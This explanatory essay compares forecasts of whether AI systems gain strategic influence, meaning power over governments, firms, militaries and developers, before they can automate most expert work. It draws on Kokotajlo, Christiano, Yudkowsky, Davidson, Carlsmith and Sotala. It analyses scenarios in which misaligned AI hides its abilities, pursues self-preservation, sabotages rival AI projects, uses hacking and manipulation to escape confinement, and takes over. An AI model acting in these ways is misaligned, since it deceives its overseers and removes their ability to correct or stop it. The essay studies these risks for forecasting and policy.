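# Whether AI systems gain strategic influence before they can automate most expert work

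## The question and what depends on the answer

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems will gain power over the actions of governments, companies, armed forces and AI developers before AI can do most of the work employers now pay trained professionals to do. Either change could come first, or both could arrive within months of each other. The order affects how much warning people would get of a dangerous system and how much AI could help them with safety before they faced one.

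### Basic terms

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. It runs programs, sends messages or changes files, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on their surroundings. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can make a transfer itself, whereas a chatbot that drafts one leaves the decision to a person.

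Expert work means paid work that needs professional skill and that people do mainly with information. Drafting a contract, designing a bridge and writing software all count, but pouring the concrete for the bridge does not.

Strategic influence means an AI system's power to shape what governments, companies, armed forces or AI developers do, or to control resources they depend on. A model whose advice a defence ministry routinely follows has some influence, as does an agent that divides a developer's computing power among research projects, and neither has to be hostile. A very capable system may have none if nobody uses it to make important decisions or gives it control over important resources.

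The danger is that misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, will gain influence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the arguments for expecting such systems. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that current training methods produce misalignment by accident, so the most straightforward way to build advanced AI would probably end with people losing control unless developers took specific countermeasures. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues added in 2025 that self-preservation may emerge as a goal whatever a system's other goals are, because it cannot achieve them once it is switched off. Skill at deception, programming and long-term planning would then make the system harder to contain.

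Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. The term is narrower than the more common "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, malfunctioning agents could wreck a power grid, leaving neither people nor AI systems in control of it.

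People may also lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI long before a visible takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, focuses on when this loss happens, which he calls the point of no return. He thinks it is more likely to be an extended period than a single day, and that it could come years before anything dramatic happens.

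### Three possible orders

Kokotajlo sketches a world in which AI gains influence before it automates most expert work. A government joins with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres to train one enormous model. The model thinks about as well as a person but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is rather bad at recognising and handling objects, but good at science and at predicting what people will do. No law firm or engineering office would replace its staff with it at that price. The model persuades the government that certain restrictions are enough for safety, despite protests from safety researchers, and the point of no return passes while most professionals are still doing their own work.

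Automation could also come before strategic influence. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the future of AI, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expected gradual progress. Poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones until they greatly sped up programming, with similar gains in many other industries. He estimated that Google made up about 1 per cent of the US economy at the time. In his scenario, Google and its peers make up 10 to 20 per cent before any AI system can end the world. For expert work, a similar path would mean that accountants and engineers hand most of their tasks to AI, and courts begin to decide who is liable for its mistakes, while the systems still work under narrow permissions and could not steer a government ministry even if they tried.

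The two changes might also happen at nearly the same time. Kokotajlo allows for this if the important skills turn out to be closely related, in which case AI would go from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, then to doing everything well and cheaply. A developer might train a model to run a research group and find within the year that the same general skill lets it plan the company's strategy and negotiate with its regulator. The model could also do most of a law firm's work, but the developer would already be basing its next decisions on the model's advice when law firms had barely begun testing it.

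### What depends on the order

If automation comes first, economic change can serve as a warning. A fall in the hiring of junior lawyers, or a jump in what software firms produce, would appear in ordinary statistics while the systems responsible were still too weak to do irreversible harm. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the 2021 debate, explains that gradual progress would give researchers time to test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond, and bring governments in. If the change were abrupt, researchers would have to prepare every safeguard without such systems to test, while conventional opinion still put transformative AI thirty years away.

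If AI systems gain strategic influence before they can automate most expert work, a calm labour market is no evidence of safety. Kokotajlo objects to a similar and common inference, that AI able to transform the economy must be at least five years off because otherwise it would already have massive commercial uses. A misaligned system might even hide its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity but would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of it. If its IQ doubles every six months, it does best to feign weakness for a year, and during that year AI would add less to the economy than it could.

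Economic change is one possible warning, but there could be others. Kokotajlo also counts "warning shots", smaller failures that people can learn from, and he describes a scenario in which profitable uses of weaker AI have alarmed everyone before the point of no return, although growth has not yet sped up. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues already treat some behaviour of present models as an early warning of loss of control, including a tendency to recognise when they are being tested. So if AI systems gained strategic influence before they could automate most expert work, people would have less warning but might still have some.

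The order also affects how alarmed governments and the public would already be when a dangerous system appeared. Christiano expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and nearly everyone was already alarmed. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would help much. He pointed out that the world was alarmed about Covid-19, yet the US drug regulator still moved slowly, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had mostly supplied themselves.

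For governments, this is partly a question of when to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting is much less risky if AI systems can automate most expert work before they gain strategic influence, because more of the evidence is then available before the danger arises.

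The order also matters for safety research, which is itself expert work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) criticises a plan to build an AI at expert level or above in AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy safe general-purpose systems. The hope is that a trustworthy AI researcher is easier to build than a trustworthy general-purpose AI, because research is a narrower task with a smaller attack surface. If automation comes first, developers could have AI systems do much of the safety research before any system was able to take over. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* rejects the plan partly because it expects no distinct moment at which general AI arrives, and no clear interval beforehand in which to do the research. If influence comes first, the problem is worse, since the systems doing the safety research might already influence which results the developer believes.

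Some of this dependence exists now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight, and warn that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify the arrangement.

What is worth doing today depends on whether people expect AI systems to gain strategic influence before or after they can automate most expert work. People who expect a gradual approach have less reason to settle every technical detail in advance, and more reason to build the capacity to guide governments and companies as many new technologies arrive. Those who expect little warning have to do the technical work first.

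### How the question arose

The question grew out of an older argument about "takeoff", which the research group AI Impacts describes as the passage of AI from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. This classification left open which events would mark the beginning and the end.

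*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in one year requires growth of 100 per cent, and doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth anyone has lived through.

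Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build, so somebody would build it earlier, and that it would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. A "slow" takeoff therefore meant that AI would have large effects sooner, before the most powerful systems existed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

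In that argument, growth and military power rise together. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that faster growth and a point of no return are separate effects of AI ability, which may depend on different abilities and each follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. He thought it reasonably likely that the point of no return would come before growth sped up, because of the skills that politics and war require and the time it takes to rebuild an economy. He also accepted that it could come years after growth sped up.

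Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked through Christiano's essay section by section on 14 September 2021 and then debated him in writing; MIRI (2021) posted the transcript that November. Yudkowsky argued that economic growth depends on regulators' permission. He said that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. He also said that flawless machine translation would leave many barriers to trade and migration standing, because those barriers are not about language. His most concrete example was a company whose AI ends the world. The same technology could drive a car properly, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car for sale, because a misaligned AI does not have to wait for approval as a carmaker does.

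Christiano answered that self-driving cars would very probably be on the roads by then, so the important question was whether technical improvements could reach the cars already in use. He also pointed to factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. He said some jurisdictions might refuse to build such things, but the whole world was unlikely to refuse. Yudkowsky replied that the rich countries' regulators all make the same mistakes. He also had a reason unrelated to regulation for expecting catastrophe without an earlier boom. He thought the first system to reach real generality would behave like a nuclear pile, which produces very little until its reaction sustains itself.

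Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to name a forecast that would distinguish their views in advance. Christiano suggested asking whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any disaster, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky conceded that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the start of the future Christiano described.

This exchange used growth in output as its measure. Automation of expert work is a different measure, closer to the one Tom Davidson used in a model of takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate of about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Growth and automation can diverge widely. AI might draw up the plans for a housing estate in an afternoon, but the houses would still have to wait for permits and bricklayers. Yudkowsky imagined growth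 without much automation, in which a fairly crude text generator persuades voters on Twitter to open borders and permit house building, and so doubles world output in four years. In that story, the AI's influence causes the growth while experts keep their jobs.

Yudkowsky's point about regulation also applies less to expert work than to economic growth. Much expert work passes between offices as text or code that no authority has to approve, although medicine and law require licences. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income from AI, he would look to a lightly regulated field such as coding tools.

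The answer can reverse depending on whether automation is measured by economic output or by what AI is able to do. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people invent technologies that could speed up growth several years before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to cause a point of no return. But the technologies spread slowly, and the point of no return passes before growth picks up. If those technologies included AI that could do most expert work, the ability to automate that work came years before the point of no return, even though the growth came after it.

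## Defining the two thresholds

Several choices of definition can reverse the order of the two thresholds, including whether automation is measured by economic output or by ability. Two forecasters who expect the same events might still disagree about which threshold comes first, because one counts legal work as automated once a model could do it and the other counts it only after AI has replaced the lawyers.

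### Expert work

"Most expert work" could mean anything over half of it, but forecasters often use 99 per cent. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates that AI will take three years to go from automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He acknowledges that the 20 per cent starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as driving could account for 5 per cent, while at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. He gives a one-in-ten chance that the span from 20 to 100 per cent takes less than about four months, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 20 years. Moving the threshold from "over half" to "99 per cent" might therefore hardly change the date, or might change it by more than a decade.

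Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post about his draft report, explains why he is so unsure how long the span will be. It could be short because the tasks within a job depend on one another in messy ways. Businesses normally take decades to rearrange work so that a machine can do part of a job, and in that time AI might learn to do the whole job. The span could be long because AI has large advantages only on some tasks, such as those where training data are plentiful or where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

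The share of work AI can do also depends on how work is measured. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Suppose a firm pays half its wages to ten partners and half to ninety clerks, and AI learns to do everything the clerks do. It can then do half the firm's work by value, but replace 90 per cent of its staff. Counting whole jobs can make an even larger difference. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks in every job but no job completely, it can replace nobody outright. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations.

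The list of tasks has to come from a stated year, because people take up new tasks when machines do the old ones. Davidson estimates that people may already have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. By that estimate, a list from 1700 would put the "over half" threshold well in the past, even though no machine has taken over.

Forecasts also cover different kinds of work. Many include only jobs that people can do entirely remotely. These include much routine work, such as answering customers' calls, but not the work of a barrister who has to appear in court. Davidson's broader category of "cognitive tasks" covers anything a person could in principle do remotely and anything the human brain does, so it includes the part of a plumber's job that involves making sense of what he sees under the sink. The broadest category is all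 tasks, including the plumber's work with the wrench. AI needs capable robots for that, so a forecaster who expects robots to lag will give a later date even if he expects AI to automate office work quickly.

A forecaster also has to choose between work that AI could do (automatable) and work that it does in practice (automated). Davidson adds a step between the two. In his terms, AI can "perform" a task if it is capable enough, but it can "automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to run a copy in place of every person who does it now. Neither term requires anyone to have lost work. For example, if a single excellent AI accountant took up an entire data centre, AI could perform accountancy but not automate it.

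AI may be able to do tasks long before people use it for them. Davidson's three-year estimate covers only what AI could do. If the systems are aligned, he expects their actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions. If the systems are misaligned, he expects their effects to grow faster than their abilities, since they could at some point override the people who had been limiting their use.

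How much AI can do also depends on how long engineers have to set it up. A model without access to a hospital's records cannot draft discharge letters, but it might draft them well after six months' work on data connections, checks and staff procedures. Davidson accounts for this with the word "readily". In his report, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes the task requires, and could finish them within one year if they made this a priority.

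The wording in the earlier post is slightly different: "<1 year of work spent engineering and rearranging workflows". A year of work could mean one engineer for twelve months, whereas under the report's version, a bank could put 500 engineers on the job as long as they finished within the year. A one-month limit would exclude many tasks that a one-year limit admits, even if the model were the same. The profit condition also rules out most office work for Kokotajlo's imagined model at $10,000 an hour, however well the model could do it.

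Even with an agreed definition, forecasts can differ enormously. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), a written debate, three forecasters said when AI systems would be able to replace 99 per cent of current fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were:

- 4 years for Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI
- 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy
- 40 years for Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch

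Counted from November 2023, these forecasts give dates of about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Much of the disagreement concerned transfer, engineering time and how far to trust models of AI progress. Erdil was very unsure of his date and gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

The question was about ability. Cotra made this explicit when she gave a 25 per cent chance of "drop-in replacements" existing within three or four years, whether or not they had been rolled out everywhere. Erdil thought actual use would come later. Asked about perfect digital copies of a productive person, he expected a delay of a few years, perhaps as much as a decade, because people would not start using the technology immediately.

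Ninety-nine per cent is also a late threshold. The debate's moderator guessed that most people's "timelines" refer to something earlier, and Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint. The medians are therefore not estimates of when AI will do just over half of remote work or when it will gain influence.

### Levels of influence

At the lowest level of strategic influence, an AI system sways single decisions, as when an assistant persuades an official to choose one chip supplier over another. At a higher level, people routinely follow its advice. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the AI is in control.

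Sotala calls a higher level a "major strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is higher still and is enough for complete world domination. An AI that could destroy civilisation only by also destroying itself would have a major advantage but not a decisive one.

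One of Sotala's scenarios involves several of these levels. Google starts following an AI strategic adviser's recommendations on product launches and grows more powerful. The AI nudges Google towards increasingly questionable actions. It also writes code too complex for people to understand, which detects and quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power without the AI ever having to escape.

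Takeover ability is close to a decisive strategic advantage, but a group of systems can have it even if none of them could dominate the world alone. Being able to take over also differs from trying to. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. Because the other might move first, each has a reason to act early, and might attempt a takeover with only a slim chance of success. Takeover ability also doesn't require self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could keep themselves running if every human died.

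Some writers define the levels by harm done. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes AI systems seeking power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage, from the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. Both are events, and AI systems could be able to cause either one for years without doing so. Work counts as "automatable" as soon as AI could do it, so comparing it with these events would make automation seem to come earlier than it would if both thresholds were measured the same way.

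### Abilities that confer power

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support
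- hacking, for seizing other people's computers and funds, and for breaking out of confinement
- technology research, for inventing weapons, spying systems or spacecraft
- economic productivity, for earning enough to finance the takeover

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with an economic superpower could out-produce everyone else together, so it could almost certainly do most expert work already, but an AI with a hacking superpower might not be able to. One ability could also lead to others, since an AI that is very good at AI research might use it to build the social skills it lacks.

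Carlsmith sets a much lower threshold. A system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, social persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. The system should more or less fully automate the tasks in question, but it can consist of many smaller systems working together. He does not think the condition requires human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), terms that usually imply competence across most human tasks.

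He adds two other conditions. The system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world must be accurate enough to predict what gaining power would achieve. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it fails the second of these conditions.

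Carlsmith deliberately chose a weak standard, and warns that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He has not heard of an ability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists, partly because the power gained from performing a task depends on the state of the world. Sotala similarly says that the skill needed for an attack with biological weapons depends on how good the defences are. He adds that someone authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI that people put in charge of important systems would therefore need less ability than one that had to break into them.

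Several of Carlsmith's tasks, including research and engineering, are expert work. A system could meet his standard by automating part of that work, so the two thresholds overlap. But research and engineering are a small part of what professionals do, and a system that excelled only at these would leave most auditors, translators and solicitors in their jobs.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI could bring about a point of no return just by neutralising its opposition, without robot armies, because delay would then work in its favour. In 2020, he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers who liked to write blog posts. If the AI's safety method had failed, many high-status people would presumably be saying that it had worked, and the AI would only need to support them.

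Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come even without an AI that has aims of its own. A company or government that had closed its mind to the risk might use AI persuasion tools to win the argument against its critics. The people using the tools would then hold the influence. So the point of no return might come years before any system reaches the top level of influence, the ability to take over.

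When Kokotajlo asked how likely the point of no return was to come before economic growth sped up, Christiano objected that the idea depends on who would be trying to change course. If nobody does anything out of the ordinary, the outcome might have been inevitable before anyone built advanced AI, which would put the point of no return in the past. If people find unprecedented political will, he thought, the economy would most likely be growing by more than 100 per cent a year before it was too late. He did not think any reasonable definition made the point of no return very likely to come before a significant acceleration in growth. He also asked why AI had to be present at all, since public opinion might turn against concern about AI safety.

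A hypothetical case shows why the objection is strong. A developer's managers start to trust their model's account of its own safety and stop funding the team that checks it. The team loses its chance to fix the model by the end of that week. The board could still reverse the decision for another year, until the company has rebuilt all its products around the model. A government willing to seize data centres could intervene for perhaps three years after that. Each group has a different point of no return, and growth might speed up after the board's but before the government's.

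Christiano is right that a date for the point of no return means little until the forecaster names the people and the effort they could make. A forecaster could name both by estimating "the last month in which the US government could stop this, with as much effort as it put into Covid-19." That date is still hard to estimate, but two people could argue about it and mean the same thing. The forecaster should also specify that AI must have caused the loss of that ability, which addresses Christiano's example of a change in public opinion. Kokotajlo's essay includes that requirement, since it is about an "AI-induced" point of no return.

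Christiano's expectation about growth is a forecast that people with enough political will could still recover control very late. It does not follow from his point about definitions. Someone could accept everything he said about the need to specify who returns and still reject the forecast, because they think AI systems could defeat even a determined government before the economy has had time to change.

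Takeover ability is ambiguous in a similar but milder way, because whether AI systems could win depends on how hard people resist. A forecaster can reduce the ambiguity by assuming the defences governments and companies actually have at the time.

### Kokotajlo's order of events

After the 2023 debate, someone asked Kokotajlo how much work he expected AI to be able to do by the time it could overpower humanity. The questioner had noticed that people sometimes assume AI will be able to do 99 per cent of tasks before all the humans are dead, and do not realise they are assuming anything. Kokotajlo's best guess was this order:

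1. AI could do 99 per cent of the remote tasks of 2023.
2. AI has takeover ability.
3. AI could do 99 per cent of all the tasks of 2023.
4. AI actually does 99 per cent of the tasks of 2023.

He put the ability to do remote tasks before the ability to take over because he thought a takeover probably requires a general-purpose agent that can do very difficult, original research and development. He put the ability to take over before the ability to do all tasks because a takeover probably doesn't need the sophisticated robots that physical work requires. Actual automation comes last because AI systems could overpower people without first replacing them in their jobs. But he added that a group of powerful misaligned systems would plausibly wait to kill humans until it no longer needed them. He expected the first three events to happen within the same year, and possibly the same month.

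The reasons for putting takeover ability ahead of the last two events are fairly strong, because a political takeover or hacking campaign can succeed while people still do physical work such as plumbing. The first step is weaker, because an agent could be a brilliant researcher and still fail at 5 per cent of remote tasks, such as those that depend on having known a client for years. Kokotajlo's own 2020 essay also describes a route that may need much less than original research. In it, a single very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day becomes the power behind a political faction. If political skill is enough, takeover ability could come before AI can do 99 per cent of remote tasks.

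Under Davidson's forecast, changing only the share of cognitive tasks that defines the expert-work threshold can reverse the order in which AI reaches the two thresholds. He expects AI to be able to perform more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it can disempower humanity. He also thinks AI very likely could disempower humanity by the time it could replace all human cognitive output, and that this ability will probably arrive somewhat earlier. He therefore expects takeover ability to come after a threshold of over half of cognitive tasks but before one of 100 per cent.

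The order could reverse again if automation is measured by actual use. Davidson gives about a 15 per cent chance that some system will be able to disempower humanity before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he calls the figure especially unreliable. World output is about $100 trillion and about half of it pays for labour, so $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. Even if AI passes $3 trillion first, which is more likely, people might still be doing most expert work when a system becomes able to disempower humanity.

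### One system under different definitions

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for office work and improves it every year. By year 2, a firm can have the agent do over half of its remote work after spending a year on engineering. In year 3, a finance ministry that adopted the agent as an adviser stops overruling it. By year 4, a firm needs a month to set the agent up to do over half of its remote work.

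In year 5, the agent can do 99 per cent of remote tasks after a year's engineering, and it could also cause ten million deaths if it tried. In year 6, copies of it acting together could take over. Good robots arrive in year 7 and let it do almost every physical task as well. Procurement, licensing and caution slow adoption by firms, so it does not do over half of the economy's remote work until year 8. The dates are invented, but the events follow the order Kokotajlo expects.

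The table gives the threshold that comes first, and by how long, for each pair of definitions.

| Threshold for expert work | Ministry routinely follows its advice (year 3) | Major strategic advantage (year 5) | Takeover ability (year 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of remote tasks automatable, one year's engineering (year 2) | Expert work, by 1 year | Expert work, by 3 years | Expert work, by 4 years |
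| Over half of remote tasks automatable, one month's engineering (year 4) | Influence, by 1 year | Expert work, by 1 year | Expert work, by 2 years |
| 99% of remote tasks automatable, one year's engineering (year 5) | Influence, by 2 years | Same year | Expert work, by 1 year |
| 99% of all tasks automatable, one year's engineering (year 7) | Influence, by 4 years | Influence, by 2 years | Influence, by 1 year |
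| Over half of remote tasks automated (year 8) | Influence, by 5 years | Influence, by 3 years | Influence, by 2 years |

The agent reaches the expert-work threshold first in six of the fifteen cells and the influence threshold first in eight, with one tie, although the agent and its history are the same in every cell. Cutting the engineering time from a year to a month reverses the result in the ministry column.

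The right pair of definitions depends on the decision someone has to make. A government that relies on job losses as a warning should compare when AI actually does the work with the last date when the government could still act. In the example, AI does less than half of remote work when it gains takeover ability, so employment figures would understate the danger. A developer that wants AI to help with safety research should instead compare when AI gains takeover ability with when it could do that research after a realistic amount of engineering. If safety research is typical of remote work, the developer would have up to four years in which AI could do much of it before any system could take over.

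## Comparing the abilities each threshold requires

If people put every AI system to full use as soon as it was ready, the order of the two thresholds would depend only on which abilities developers built first. To automate most expert work, AI has to do more than half of a very long list of tasks well and cheaply. It can gain strategic influence through only one route, such as politics, hacking or military planning, but it needs every skill that route requires.

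Suppose AI learns to persuade officials in year 3 and to predict their reactions in year 5, but cannot carry out a plan over months until year 9. A political route to influence that requires all three skills opens in year 9. A hacking route opens in year 8, when AI learns to stay hidden in other people's networks, so AI can first gain influence that year. If AI becomes able to automate more than half of expert tasks in year 6, it reaches that threshold two years before it can gain influence. A third route that opened in year 4 would reverse the order. The date for expert work is the median of the dates on which AI learns each task. AI can gain influence as soon as one route opens, which happens when it learns the last skill that route requires.

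### Politics and war might need easier skills

Kokotajlo suggests that the skills for winning in politics or war may be easier to build than the skills for speeding up a whole economy. His evidence is mostly that AI has previously acquired skills people thought difficult before skills they thought easy. He also points out that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can speed up world growth. This may be because causing harm on a huge scale takes less skill than producing goods on that scale.

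One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent. He thinks that by then AI might well have automated enough tasks to make at least one kind of point of no return possible.

The reply also applies to expert work, since AI would have to learn a great deal before it could do more than half of that work. But the reply assumes that the skills needed for influence are of roughly average difficulty. If a takeover requires some skills from the hardest tenth, AI could do 80 per cent of expert work and still be unable to take over.

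Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonial expansion. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still roughly followed its trend since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Europeans therefore conquered much of the world long before they knew how to industrialise it. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It is weaker still for expert work, because the conquerors already had plenty of clerks, lawyers and navigators.

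### One expensive system might be enough

New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheaper as computing costs fall and algorithms improve. Kokotajlo argues that AI could therefore gain influence earlier, because one AI adviser costing a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction, whereas automating many jobs probably requires AI that costs less than the people who do them.

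His imagined system, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought, shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 20 hours to write a legal brief, for a total of $2,000. If the system needs as many hours of thought, its brief costs $200,000. To match the expert's price, it would have to finish in 12 minutes. Replacing a million such experts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $20 trillion a year, about a fifth of world output, instead of $200 billion.

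A government could run one copy of the same system as an adviser day and night for $240,000 a day, or about $88 million a year. Four copies would cost slightly less than Kokotajlo's million dollars a day. A large state or a leading AI developer could afford that for advice on its most important decisions, even if the advice were no better than a very good human adviser's, only faster or more consistent.

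The system would become competitive with the $100 expert once its price had fallen a hundredfold. That would take almost seven years if the price halved every year, or two years if it fell tenfold every year. Until then, AI could advise governments but could not profitably replace most professionals.

Recent evidence on software does not show such a large premium. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It tentatively estimates that publicly available models could complete such tasks half the time, even when the work would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate assumes the AI's budget is about the cost of paying a person to do the same work.

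Erdil observes that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like those of Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI learns harder tasks. If strategy is among the harder tasks, the first capable AI strategist may well be expensive.

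Even so, AI could become able to do most expert work before it gains strategic influence, if strategy is one of the last skills it acquires. In Kokotajlo's example, influence comes first because one expensive system acquires nearly all the important abilities at once. If developers instead build cheap systems for one profession after another, those systems could do more than half of expert work long before any system, at any price, could plan a takeover.

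### Why AI might learn expert work first

Takeover may also require more ability than the political adviser Kokotajlo described has. He later thought it probably requires a general-purpose agent capable of original research, which could already do a great deal of expert work.

Ajeya Cotra sets an even higher standard for an easy takeover. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described in 2026 a stage at which human involvement would only slow down AI production, from mining and power stations to chip factories. She calls a takeover "trivial" only at that stage, but she does not claim that an earlier one is impossible. According to another 2026 post in the newsletter, AI systems could plausibly keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

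Strategy may be hard to learn because feedback is slow. *AI Timelines* discusses the "horizon length hypothesis", which holds that AI needs more computing power to learn tasks with longer feedback loops. Someone balancing a broom discovers a mistake in less than a second, but someone running a company may wait months or years. If the hypothesis is right, winning an election or outlasting a rival state should be among the hardest tasks to train a system to do.

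Kokotajlo doubted that developers would need much training on long tasks. In his example, a system trained on 100 trillion short predictions might need only 100 million additional tasks, each lasting a million seconds (about twelve days). Cotra had also come to regard training on short tasks, followed by some tinkering, as the default. But there have been far fewer than 100 million elections and wars in history, so developers would have to use simulations or hope that skill at other long tasks carried over.

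Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recommends predicting which tasks AI will learn first from how much training data is available, how easily reward signals (information about whether an attempt succeeded) can be obtained, and how efficiently the human brain does each task. He expects AI to do well early at scientific reasoning because the brain is highly efficient at perception and movement but not at scientific reasoning.

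He does not rank strategic skills, and his method gives mixed results for them. Planning an army's supplies resembles scientific reasoning, so AI might learn it fairly early. People may have evolved to be good at judging a rival's intentions and holding a coalition together, so AI might learn those skills later. Books about politics provide plenty of text to learn from, but they rarely show what would have happened if a leader had chosen differently.

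The essay from Redwood Research shows how much feedback matters. A model can write tests for a program, run them, fix whatever fails and keep going until its budget runs out. Developers can also use the tests to reward it during training. The essay reports that AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on two large software projects. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, it made only a few days' to slightly over a week's progress.

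The author also found that AI has poor taste and judgment in many fields where developers cannot easily train it by trial and error. These abilities were improving more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent, and he thought that good taste in one field did not yet carry over well to others. Strategy depends heavily on judgment, so this is evidence against AI gaining strategic skill early. It is also evidence against the early automation of much other expert work, because no quick test can show whether a consultant's report or a legal opinion gives sound advice. The results therefore give more reason to expect AI to automate software work before it becomes skilled at strategy than to expect it to automate most expert work before then.

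Hacking offers faster feedback than most skills that confer influence. An attempt to break into a computer often succeeds or fails within seconds, so AI can practise hacking much as it practises programming. Redwood Research found that models were already quite good at hacking autonomously, especially with moderately sophisticated supporting software. But taking over through hacking would also require AI to stay hidden and turn stolen access into lasting power, and feedback on those skills is slower.

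Opponents make strategy harder because they adapt. A company that buys an AI accountant wants it to succeed, whereas a government under attack looks for ways to make the attacker fail. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that people were far better than language models at handling strange or hostile inputs. Kokotajlo replied that AI systems did not need to avoid every error, as long as they noticed and recovered from the ones they made.

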